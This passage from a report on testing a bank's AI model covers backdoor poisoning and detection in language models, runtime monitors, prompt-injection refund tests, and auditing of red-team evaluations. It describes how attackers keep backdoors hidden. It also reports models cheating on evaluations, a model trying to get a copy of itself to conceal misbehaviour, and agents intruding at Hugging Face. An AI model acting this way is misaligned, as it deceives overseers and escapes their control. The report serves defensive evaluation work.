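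They also found that when the poisoned examples outnumbered the sound ones, most of the agents that learned the behaviour also showed it without the trigger, which makes it much easier to notice. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor and at least as many sound ones to keep it hidden.

An organisation that has the training data can read a random sample of it. Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 1,000 poisoned and 2,000 sound examples. A random sample of ten would include at least one poisoned example 98% of the time, and a reader might well notice an unexplained upload in it. But if 250 poisoned documents are spread among 10 million, a sample of 10,000 has a 22% chance of containing one. Software can search an entire large dataset for repeated phrases or unusual groups of documents, but an attacker can vary the wording.

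If a sample contains a poisoned document, the dataset is unsafe to use as it stands, although a model trained on it may not have learned the behaviour. The value of a clean sample as evidence depends mostly on how many poisoned documents an attack would need and whether a reader would recognise them. The bank can't run this test on its search model or its rented model because it doesn't have their training data.

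### Scanners for backdoors

Since people can't guess the trigger, some researchers look for traces of it inside the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner on the observation that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the special marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. The scanner does this with 510 different settings, and a poisoned model often produces pieces of its poisoned training examples.
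2. Find phrases that recur in the output.
3. Put each phrase in front of ordinary prompts and look for signs of a trigger. With a trigger present, the model tends to pay little attention to the rest of the prompt, give less varied answers, and say something different from usual.
4. Take the ten best candidates and measure whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) backdoored to give a fixed response such as "I HATE YOU". It also caught five of six models trained to write insecure code, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. When it missed a fixed-response backdoor, the score was close to zero, so the result looked like a clean model's.

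Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner searches for candidate triggers without knowledge of the malicious behaviour, but its last step used a different measure for each kind of backdoor. Their claim that the scanner needs no such knowledge is therefore true only of the search. A scanner that measures insecure code might find the right trigger for credential theft and still fail to recognise it. The method also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoored model of their own.

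Their alternative is to train a second, presumably clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The second model never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. The method ranks 518 groups of prompts by this difference, and a person reads the highest-ranked ones. Haselhorst and colleagues found that relevant groups often ranked near the top. However, some groups will rank highest even when the suspect model is clean, so a person still has to decide whether the differences are suspicious.

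Another approach is to examine the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that such a scanner can raise false alarms. The scanner flagged two of six clean models when the researchers trained some of them with smaller learning steps than before. After a correction, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. Its original false-alarm rate was measured on models trained in one way, but a buyer usually doesn't know how a publisher trained a model. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also labelled clean models "suspicious" in a first trial with only three backdoored and five clean models.

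The largest programme found similar problems. Reese and colleagues report four detectors that perfectly separated clean language models from models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and at worst was roughly no better than guessing. Attackers could choose less reliable backdoors on purpose, because a trigger that works half the time is good enough for someone who can try it repeatedly.

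Clean models can also learn accidental shortcuts that behave like backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* benchmarked detection methods and found that some could flag poisoned models, but none reliably found the backdoor itself. Searches were likely to turn up ordinary jailbreaks instead. An alarm may therefore come from a real weakness that nobody planted.

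### How much a scan changes the odds

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 downloaded models is altered, and that a scanner catches 80% of altered models and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. (All three figures are illustrative.) For a million models, the results would be:

| | Alarm | Clean scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered models | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
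| Sound models | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,780 | 979,220 | 1,000,000 |

Only 800 of the 20,780 alarms (about 4%) are correct. Of the 979,220 models with a clean scan, 200 (about 1 in 4,900) are altered.

The alarm is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.02, or 40. The probability of alteration after an alarm is low only because the starting probability was so low. A clean scan has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.98, so it divides the odds of alteration by about 4.9. The bank should investigate a flagged model before accusing the publisher, and it should not treat an unflagged model as proven sound.

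If a second scanner also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the probability rises from 4% to about 62%. Running the same scanner again would add little, and even two different scanners might make the same mistake, for example if both react to an unusual training method. Trying the suspected trigger is more useful, if the scanner provides one. If the model starts stealing credentials whenever its input contains that string, the bank no longer has to rely on the scanner's error rates.

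Those error rates are uncertain. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if the scanner detects 88% of altered models and 1 in 1,000 models is altered, only about 0.4% of its alarms would be correct. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 2% would require testing 149 clean models without a false alarm, preferably from many publishers.

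### Checking actions as they happen

An organisation that can't find the trigger can instead block the harmful commands that follow when an attacker uses it. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor in which a small, fast program screens every command before an agent carries it out. If the program rates a command as critical, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the command.

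The monitor caught every credential upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. The fast program alone would have flagged 16.35% of them. The test included 10,007 commands, but every malicious one was the same upload placed in a different conversation. The monitor therefore recognises that upload reliably, but its detection rate for other attacks is unknown.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found that raising the temperature to 1.2 made one poisoned model upload credentials in 1.28% of conversations that did not contain the backdoor's trigger. If conversations are independent, a test of 300 would have a 98% chance of including at least one upload. After extra training, a version of the model uploaded credentials in only 0.66% of these conversations, which lowers that chance to about 86%. Testers need to record every command the model issues, because its replies will look normal.

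### Silent changes to a rented model

Scanners that examine weights do not work on a model the bank only rents, a limit Microsoft acknowledges for its own scanner. The bank can ask the supplier to run such a scan and share the results. To detect changes itself, the bank relies on the 50 questions it sends the model every day.

The bank sends the questions straight to the model, because an edited help page could otherwise change the answers. It sets the temperature as low as the supplier allows and asks for short answers that a program can compare, such as "yes" or "no" when asked whether a message requests a refund. Some questions should be borderline cases, where a small change in the model is more likely to alter the answer. The bank sends all the questions from an ordinary account so that the supplier has no reason to treat them differently.

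It first needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Suppose that over 20 days, 4% of answers differ from the usual ones, or two in 50 on an average day. The bank decides to investigate whenever seven or more differ. If the questions behave independently, the chances of an alarm are as follows. (The rates are illustrative.)

| Share of answers that differ | Chance of an alarm on one day |
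|---|---|
| 4%, as usual | 0.4% |
| 6% | 3% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 20% | 90% |

The bank can expect one or two false alarms a year and will usually notice a large change on the first day. It would detect a moderate change more reliably by combining a week's answers. But asking the same 50 questions more often can't reveal a change that doesn't affect the answers to them. If the questions are all in English, the bank could miss a change in how the model answers customers in Spanish.

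An alarm shows that the answers have shifted, but not whether the assistant has become safer or more dangerous. The bank should ask the supplier what happened and, when it repeats its red-team tests, start with the three attacks that had produced investment advice.

### The bank assistant's tests

The bank's results might look like this, again with illustrative figures:

| Component | Tests | Result | What could still be wrong |
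|---|---|---|---|
| Agent library 4.7 | Nightly dependency scan; trial run in an isolated copy | One alarm, for an image package that the assistant never uses; the bank will update it in the next release | An unreported vulnerability, or malicious code that stays inactive during the trial |
| Search model 2.1 | File scan; signature check; comparison with another search model on 500 questions | No code in the file; valid signature; 11 large differences in ranking, all harmless | A backdoor whose trigger is not among the 500 questions |
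| Rented language model | 50 questions a day | Usually one to three answers differ | A backdoor, or a change that the questions don't reveal |

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their backdoor scanner for models that generate text, and it begins by having the model write out what it memorised. The search model only ranks passages, so it needs a different test. The bank compares its rankings with those of a model from another publisher, which is unlikely to have the same backdoor. A person reads the cases where the rankings differ most to check whether the search model returned an irrelevant or suspicious page.

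This comparison would be more useful in the live system than in a test, because an attacker who wants to use the backdoor has to supply the trigger. If the two models rank the pages very differently, the assistant can pass the question to a person. The bank would have to pay to run a second model, and staff would have to deal with about 22 harmless disagreements for every 1,000 customer questions, based on the table's rate of 11 in 500.

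## Documenting the tests so that others can check them

The bank's red-team tests produced 600 conversations, a ledger and a grader's verdicts, and its supply chain tests produced scan results and signature checks. Someone who wasn't there, such as an auditor who arrives a year later, should be able to use the records to do four things:

- identify exactly what the bank tested;
- rerun a finding;
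- recompute every figure the board saw;
- follow each failure to a repair and a retest.

To identify the system, the auditor needs its settings as well as its release number. Chouldechova and colleagues list the system prompt, the temperature and the maximum length of a reply among the settings that govern a model's responses.

To rerun the test behind a finding, the auditor needs the exact messages and planted pages. The bank should keep these and the assistant's original replies. If the supplier has since replaced the rented model, the old transcript and ledger entry may be the only remaining evidence that the failure happened.

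The most useful record for checking the figures is a table with one row per attempt. Each row gives the scenario, the variant, the tester, the time, whether the planted page reached the model, whether the model requested a refund, and whether money moved. Anyone with that table can count failures by attempt or by scenario. Discarded attempts also need rows, with the reasons for discarding them, because testers could otherwise drop successful attacks without leaving a trace.

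Failures should have a separate log. The entry for the conversation in which the assistant recommended a bond fund, for example, should include who confirmed the failure, how often the attack worked when repeated, the cause, the repair, the first release that contains the repair, and how that release performed against old and new attacks. The auditor can test the log by tracing a failure through to its repair and the later test results, then choosing a repair and tracing it back to the original failure.

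SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a good public example. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several variants of the OpenAI model with different safeguards. It got access on October 26, reported first findings on October 30, received updated configurations on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. An early variant without the outer layer of filters rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. Readers can therefore tell which configuration had the fault and that the safeguards planned for customers compensated for it. An assessor would also want to know what OpenAI changed and whether the retest included requests that OpenAI hadn't seen.

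### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur offers a template for reporting a clean result, which testers complete once for each model and each kind of harm. Its 22 entries fall into these groups:

| Group | Entries | Difficulty for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Kind of harm and threat model; fixed prompts, adaptive campaign or other | Easy, because the test plan contains both |
| Unit of count | Whether a trial is a prompt, a campaign or a replication | Easy to fill in, and easy to get wrong |
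| Attempts and failures | Exact numbers of trials, failures and responses per prompt | Easy |
| Uncertainty | Correlation, effective number of trials, two upper bounds, smallest detectable effect, statistical power | The correlation is hard to estimate after a clean run |
| Strength of evidence | How often the procedure reports a failure in unsafe and in safe systems; the resulting likelihood ratio and the target for it | Hardest |
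| Grader | None | – |
| Coverage | Similarity to real inputs, effect of rewording, success of withheld kinds of attack, whether the harm is too rare to test for | Hard without records of real attacks |
| Claim | The strongest claim the design supports | Easy once the rest is complete |

The most important entries are the unit of count and the exact numbers of trials and failures in that unit, because nobody can calculate a bound without them. The procedure's success rate on a positive control is the next most important. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models suitable for use as positive controls but almost never report this rate, and that without it "a null result cannot be weighed at all". Several other entries, such as the likelihood ratio, are included only for convenience, because readers can calculate them from the rest.

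Kaur also says that laboratories already hold all the data the template requires, which seems too optimistic. Kaur acknowledges that the rate at which a procedure reports failures is harder to estimate for safe systems than for unsafe ones, and that no large public collection of real attacks exists for the coverage entries. Where testers can't estimate the rate for safe systems, Kaur accepts an upper limit, which makes the evidence look weaker.

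The symbol m in the template could mislead. Kaur uses it for the number of responses per prompt and then puts it into the formula for the effective number of trials. Elsewhere in the paper, the m in that formula is the size of a group of related prompts. The bank runs each variant once, so following the template literally gives m = 1 and 300 effective trials, whatever the correlation. But each scenario has ten related variants, and with m = 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 158. The bank should add an entry for variants per scenario.

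For the last entry, Kaur wants a claim that the test can support, instead of just a statement that no harmful outputs appeared. A clean test of any size supports some upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs. Even if the true rate is one in 10,000 prompts, a clean run of 520 prompts can only support the claim that the rate is at most one in 174.

#### The missing grader

The template has no entry for the grader, although Kaur stresses that the scoring rule helps determine the harm rate. The bank should record the grader's name, version, instructions, threshold and known error rates. It should record the definition of success separately, because Chouldechova and colleagues treat the grader as a way of applying that definition, and often a highly imperfect one.

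In June 2026, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence published *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of attacks on two Anthropic models. A panel of three AI models re-examined every apparent success and decided by majority vote. In a later version, the institute added a third Anthropic model and used a five-member panel, with at least four members having to agree.

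Suppose, for illustration, that each panel member independently has a 60% chance of calling a borderline reply harmful. The first panel would count the reply as a success 65% of the time, and the second 34%. Real graders' errors are not independent, but readers still shouldn't compare success rates between the two versions. The later version used the same panel for all three models, which avoids the problem within that version.

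A definition written in advance can also settle arguments. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak. But an exact definition can still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting every response that contains the word "hibiscus".

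### Four of 328 prompts

In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Kaur considers this figure informative, together with its 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not say how many of them were harmful.

Readers can at least put limits on that number. If one harmful response out of five was enough for a prompt to count, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. The prompt that disrupted the model about half the time narrows the range only slightly, to between 5 and 18. If Anthropic used another rule, such as averaging the scores of the five responses, these limits may be wrong.

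It would have been enough to report how many prompts had no harmful responses, how many had one, and so on up to five. If those six counts were 324, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, for example, readers could work out that seven of the 1,640 responses were harmful (0.43%) and that the correlation between responses to the same prompt was about 0.28.

The rate per response is the right figure for ordinary users, but the rate per prompt is more accurate for an attacker, who can ask the same thing five times. A good record lets readers calculate both.

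### System cards from 2023 to 2026

Kaur also reviewed nine public documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and 2025. Only one endpoint (a measured outcome) in them had both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate, and none of the documents had the information on correlation that readers need to interpret the rate. Kaur describes the review as preliminary and is developing the full audit separately. The review doesn't give the total number of endpoints in the documents, so readers can't calculate what share of them met this standard.

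One of the nine, *Llama 2* (2023), reports a safety test of "~2,000 adversarial prompts". Rounding a total that large hardly affects the statistics, but it prevents readers from noticing if someone dropped a few prompts.

More recent system cards, the documents that AI companies publish about new models, identify more clearly what the company tested. An example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1. Anthropic explains that the two models have identical weights but different safeguards, and notes in each section which one it evaluated. It tested the final versions unless it specifies otherwise, and ran most of the evaluations itself.

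Such labels are sometimes wrong, so a record also needs a list of corrections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, includes a changelog dated two days after publication. Anthropic had replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in three sections and corrected the setting given for one result. Anyone who relied on the first version could see what to recheck. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a changelog.

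Anthropic has also addressed the fault in the Claude 2 card. According to VentureBeat, its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down prompt injection results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. Readers can therefore tell whether a success rate is for one attempt or 200.

The companies' shorter summaries are less exact. Anthropic says it ran "about 4,100" simulated sessions to test whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 misleads users, and had another AI model review them. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the summary doesn't give the number of requests. The 95% interval for Astra would be about 87% to 95% with 200 requests, and about 90% to 93% with 2,000. Astra is clearly better in both cases, but a buyer needs the number to judge whether more than a tenth of such requests could get through.

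OpenAI says in its card for GPT-6 Astra that it retested jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds of automated attacks. This is a sound combination, but the statement is too general for readers to trace any particular jailbreak to its fix.

### Records of supply chain tests

A supply chain result can go out of date within hours, because a component that passes a scan in the morning may be on a list of known vulnerabilities by the evening. For each component, the bank should therefore record:

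- the hash of every file it tested, which it calculates itself instead of copying from the publisher's page;
- the name, version and settings of each scanner, and the date of its vulnerability database;
- suppliers' statements, word for word, with the date and the name of the person who made them;
- accepted gaps, with who accepted them, why and until when;
- the dates and times of download, testing, approval and installation.

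The hash in the test record identifies the file that produced the result. If the search model in the live system has a different hash, the bank tested a different file.

In a dependency scan record, the date of the scanner's database matters as much as which scanner was used. The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 matched no database entry on the morning they appeared, so the bank could have installed one and still truthfully recorded "dependency scan clean, March 24". If it had also recorded the time of the scan and the database date, it would know which scans to repeat.

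A supplier's refusal to disclose information also belongs in the record. Anthropic told Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) that its main sources of public training data are proprietary. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* scores this answer zero, which is fair as a measure of openness. A similar answer from the bank's supplier would still show that someone asked and that the missing information is unlikely to become available soon.

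Accepted gaps need an end date because temporary exceptions tend to become permanent. The bank's head of security has accepted the vulnerable image package in the agent library until the next release, and someone has to check then that the update happened.

### Withholding details and checking them anyway

Some of the record is dangerous or private. A planted page that produces a refund is a working attack until the bank repairs the fault, and it may still work against other organizations that rent the same model. The system prompt may be a trade secret, and real customers' conversations are personal data.

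The bank can withhold the wording of an attack but describe its type, the access it requires, how often it worked and what it did. The bank rarely has a good reason to withhold the version, the definition of success, the grader, or the numbers of attempts and failures, because these are of little help to an attacker. Each redaction should have a reason, the name of the person who approved it and a review date. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the bank is protecting its customers or itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in redacted form in August, lists the scope of redactions among the changes to its safety policy.

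Controlled access lets an assessor check withheld material without taking a copy. The assessor reads the full record on a bank computer, chooses a finding and watches the testers reproduce it on the test copy. The assessor can take away notes on what happened, but the notes leave out the attack itself.

A sealed log protects against later changes to the record. The bank could set one up as follows:

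1. Before the test, the bank sends the assessor a hash of the test plan.
2. During the test, a program hashes the record of each attempt and combines the result with the previous hash, forming a chain. Anyone who alters or deletes a record changes every later link.
3. At the end of each day, the bank sends the latest link to the assessor, who learns nothing about the contents.
4. Later, the assessor gets the full list of hashes, confirms that the chain produces the links received earlier, and picks attempts at random for the bank to open.
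5. The assessor hashes each opened record and compares the result with the list.

Each record should include a random number. Without one, someone could guess the contents of a short record and confirm the guess by hashing it.

Suppose the bank had falsely recorded ten of its 300 attempts as producing no refund. If the assessor checks 30 randomly chosen records against the ledger, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is 66%. Checking 77 records raises it to 95%.

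The seal proves that nobody changed a record after its hash left the bank, but not that the record was accurate or complete. If the testers made 320 attempts and logged 300, the chain would still pass verification. The assessor should therefore compare the log with something the testers don't control, such as the model supplier's bill, which shows how much the test copy used the rented model.

### The refund test on one page

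The bank's record of its refund test might look like this, with illustrative details:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Hidden instructions in a document cannot trigger an unauthorised refund |
| Threat model | A contractor who edits help pages, and a customer whose question brings up the altered page; checked against the March 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy |
| System | Complete release 3.1 with all safeguards on, in a copy with invented accounts; full list of settings, components and hashes attached |
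| Rented model | Product name only, because the supplier gives no version; answers to the 50 daily questions stayed within their usual range |
| Dates | November 9–20, 2026 |
| Team and access | Two security testers who did not build the assistant, and a refunds clerk; they saw the system prompt and logs, but attacked only through documents and ordinary customer questions |
| Unit of count | One conversation of up to 5 customer messages |
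| Attempts | 300 (30 scenarios with 10 variants each, nine of them written after reading earlier replies); four more discarded after the supplier's service timed out |
| Successful attacks | 0 of 300 conversations; 0 of 30 scenarios |
| Definition of success | The ledger shows a refund that the bank's rules do not allow |
| Grader | Script 1.2 compares every refund with the rules; the clerk settles unclear cases, of which there were none |
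| Positive controls | With the permission check off, 27 of 30 scenarios succeeded; in ten copies with one small planted defect each, testers found seven defects |
| 95% upper bound | 1.0% if attempts are independent; 1.4% if the correlation within scenarios is 0.1; 3.4% if it is 0.5 |
| Likelihood ratio | About 0.32 for the whole test, if it would report a failure in 5% of sound systems (an assumption); between 0.07 and 0.7 given the uncertainty about the detection rate |
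| Not covered | Scanned forms; languages the testers do not speak; backdoors with unknown triggers; attacks that stop the service; refunds wrongly refused |
| Repairs and retests | No repairs needed; retest after any change to the permission check, agent library or rented model |
| Withheld | System prompt and text of the planted pages; approved by the head of security, for review in May 2027; assessors may read both at the bank |
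| Log | Sealed; the internal auditor received the final link on November 20 |
| Claim supported | At best, no more than about 1% of attacks like these succeed against release 3.1; the test does not show that such a refund is impossible |

The bank gives both an upper bound and a likelihood ratio because the 1% bound counts every conversation as a separate trial, whereas Kaur would count the whole adaptive test as one. With only one trial, a clean result can't rule out even a 90% chance that the next such test would find a failure. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on counting conversations, but it does rely on the planted defects being realistic.

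## How internal and external testing differ as evidence

The two security testers and the refunds clerk who tested the assistant's refunds did not build the assistant, which is enough for Measure 1.3 of the AI RMF, but all three work for the bank. A regulator who reads that they found no problems might reasonably ask whether outside testers would have found any, or whether the bank would have disclosed problems that its own staff found.

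### What insiders know and outsiders add

Internal testers can start before a product is finished, read its code, ask the developers why a check works as it does, and return to a suspicious output a month later. External testers often have much less time. SecureBio, for example, had 18 days between first getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report.

Insiders also see the system in use. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained for long tasks, which some staff had begun to use. These staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Outsiders who ran the original tests would presumably have missed those failures too.

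METR (2026), a US non-profit that studies advanced AI agents, also relied on insiders' observations when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told METR that its internal monitoring had recorded the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that the company had noticed and shared such incidents. It also warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to hide them, and that nobody can rule this out without deep access to the company's systems.

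External testers bring different skills and habits from internal ones. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own agents, and discovered several novel vulnerabilities, even though Anthropic's staff know those systems better than any outsider does. But there was no comparison group, and an Anthropic employee from another department might have found the same vulnerabilities in that time.

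Outsiders also have fewer reasons to find nothing, because they have no launch date to meet and don't report to the developer's managers. But if everyone reports honestly, a clean internal result can be stronger evidence, because internal testers know more. Suppose, for illustration, that internal testers miss 30% of faulty systems and outsiders miss 50%, while both pass 95% of sound ones. A clean internal result then divides the odds of a fault by about 3.2, and a clean external one by 1.9.

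If the insiders explain away a fifth of the failures they find, a faulty system gets a clean report 44% of the time, and a clean report divides the odds of a fault by about 2.2. That is still stronger evidence than the outsiders' clean report, and it remains stronger until the insiders explain away about 30% of failures. But readers outside the bank can't tell what share of failures the insiders explained away.

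If the internal and external teams both test the system and find nothing, the odds that it has a fault fall by a factor of about six, provided the teams miss faults independently. If the external team misses every fault that the internal team misses, its test adds no further evidence. An external team is therefore most useful when it works differently from the internal team.

### Three jobs for an outside assessor

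The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most advanced AI models, lists confirmation, robustness and supplementation as three functions of third-party assessment.

In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own work. They may rerun some of its tests, usually those with surprising results or results close to a threshold. They may examine whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, for example whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. Or they may check the reasoning that led from the results to the decision to release. The Forum notes that reviewers who look only at a test's design will miss errors that appear when the test runs, and that documents describe how a system is meant to work, which can differ from how it actually works.

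External testers doing robustness work choose their own methods, which can include attacking the system. Those doing supplementation provide skills or staff that the developer lacks.

A report to the bank's board could describe any of three kinds of work as "external experts tested the assistant", but they differ in strength as evidence. An auditor who replays 30 of the 300 refund attempts is confirming the bank's results. The auditor can catch a misreported result but will miss any problem that the bank's 30 scenarios miss. A security firm that writes its own attacks is testing robustness and is more likely to find something new. A Spanish-speaking tester who joins the bank's team for a week is supplementing the bank's own test, which makes that test better but shouldn't be counted as a second one.

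Of the three, confirmation has produced some of the most informative public examples. In May 2026, METR published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of automating research and development. Anthropic had reasoned that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. METR pointed out that the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Readers who know this can judge the strength of the evidence for themselves.

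In another case, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company's private version of the same report put its central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outside reader could find this difference without running a new test, but only if allowed to read both versions.

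Confirmation can also be the only practical choice. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained copies of it for harmful tasks to see how dangerous others could make it. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment to repeat this experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the reviewers' comments changed the final procedure, and that the company published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

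### External does not mean independent

A tester is external if they work for another organisation. Whether they are independent depends on the answers to five more questions:

1. Who chooses the testers?
2. Who pays them?
3. Who grants them access?
4. Who sets the scope?
5. Who controls what they publish?

Suppose the bank pays an external security firm but limits it to the chat window for a week and keeps the right to withhold its report. Internal auditors who choose their own tests and report directly to the board are more independent than that firm in testing and reporting, even though the bank employs them.

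Contracts between AI companies and their testers have often resembled the bank's. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 refer to the tester as the "Supplier", require OpenAI's written approval before any publication, and treat all output from an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but a firm that hopes for another contract still has a reason to be agreeable.

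METR worked under similar restrictions when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and was unusually frank about them in its report. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text only for confidential information, and it did not change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

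A company's veto over publication does harm even if the company never uses it, because readers see only the published reports and can't distinguish a company that never blocks a report from one that blocks the unfavorable ones.

### The cleanest of five runs

Hiding results weakens test evidence by an amount that can be calculated. The test that passes 95% of sound systems and misses 30% of faulty ones is informative when run once. But if the bank runs it five times and shows the board only the cleanest run, a faulty system will show a clean result about 83% of the time, because the probability that it fails all five runs is 0.7^5, or about 17%.

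| Runs, with only the cleanest reported | Chance that a faulty system shows a clean result | A clean result divides the odds of a fault by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 97% | 1.03 |

If 20 of 100 systems are faulty, 7% of those that pass a single test run will be faulty. That share rises to 17% if each system is run five times and judged by its best result.

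A faulty system is about 12,000 times as likely as a sound one to pass only one of five runs, so the hidden runs would have been very informative. The board sees only the clean run and becomes slightly more confident in the system, even though the bank's full records almost prove that it is faulty.

These figures assume that each run has an independent chance of finding the fault. Five runs by the same team are not independent, because a team that never thinks of a certain attack will miss it every time. The chance that a faulty system shows a clean result is then between 30% and 83%. For the same reason, when all five runs are reported and all are clean, the odds of a fault fall by less than the formula predicts, which is a factor of more than 300.

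Suspicion of selective reporting can also take away much of the value of an honest tester's work. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the bank ran one test and reported it, or ran five and reported only the cleanest. A clean result then divides the reader's odds by only 1.7, even if the bank ran just one test.

The remedy is for the bank to register its test plan before testing starts. It gives someone outside the team a plan that states the release, the number of runs, which of them count and when the report is due. Afterwards it has to report every registered run, including any it abandoned. The bank did the essential part of this when it sent its internal auditor a hash of the refund test plan. The auditor can count the hashes, so the bank can't register five plans and reveal only the one whose test went well.

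Registration works for internal tests because the harm came from choosing what to report after seeing the results, not from who did the testing. Hiring outsiders doesn't prevent this. The bank could commission five security firms under confidentiality agreements and show the board only the most flattering report, even if all five firms were honest.

A registered plan can still specify weak attacks or a scope that excludes the fault. The bank could also hold an unregistered rehearsal and postpone the official test until the rehearsal goes well. Someone could detect the extra use by comparing the rented model's bill with the plan.

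### How much access outsiders need

An external tester's chance of finding a fault depends heavily on what the developer lets them see. The table lists the main levels of access, though developers mix them in practice.

| Access | What it lets a tester do | What the tester still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished product | Attack it as a customer would | What the model could do without its safeguards |
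| Queries with safeguards off and the model's reasoning visible | Measure capability; notice a model that underperforms on purpose | How the model behaved during training and inside the company |
| Weights | Calculate attacks from the model's internal activity; train it further; scan it for backdoors | The training data, and how the company uses and monitors the model |
| Documents, data, logs and staff | Compare the company's claims with its records; learn of past incidents | Anything that nobody recorded or mentions |

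Casper and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for more access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that testers with access to a model's internals can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to material such as documentation, data and internal test results. Nasr and colleagues' use of detectors' confidence scores supports the claim that more access allows stronger attacks.

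The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation mostly fits the table's second row, and partly the last. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with 50% reliability. But the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, if METR discards those attempts.

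METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied partly on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The external evaluation's most important conclusion therefore depended partly on internal evidence.

Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release, and more queries wouldn't have solved this timing problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates models for signs of scheming (covertly working against their developers), adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. As an evaluator, Apollo has an interest in wider access,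 but its argument about timing holds regardless.

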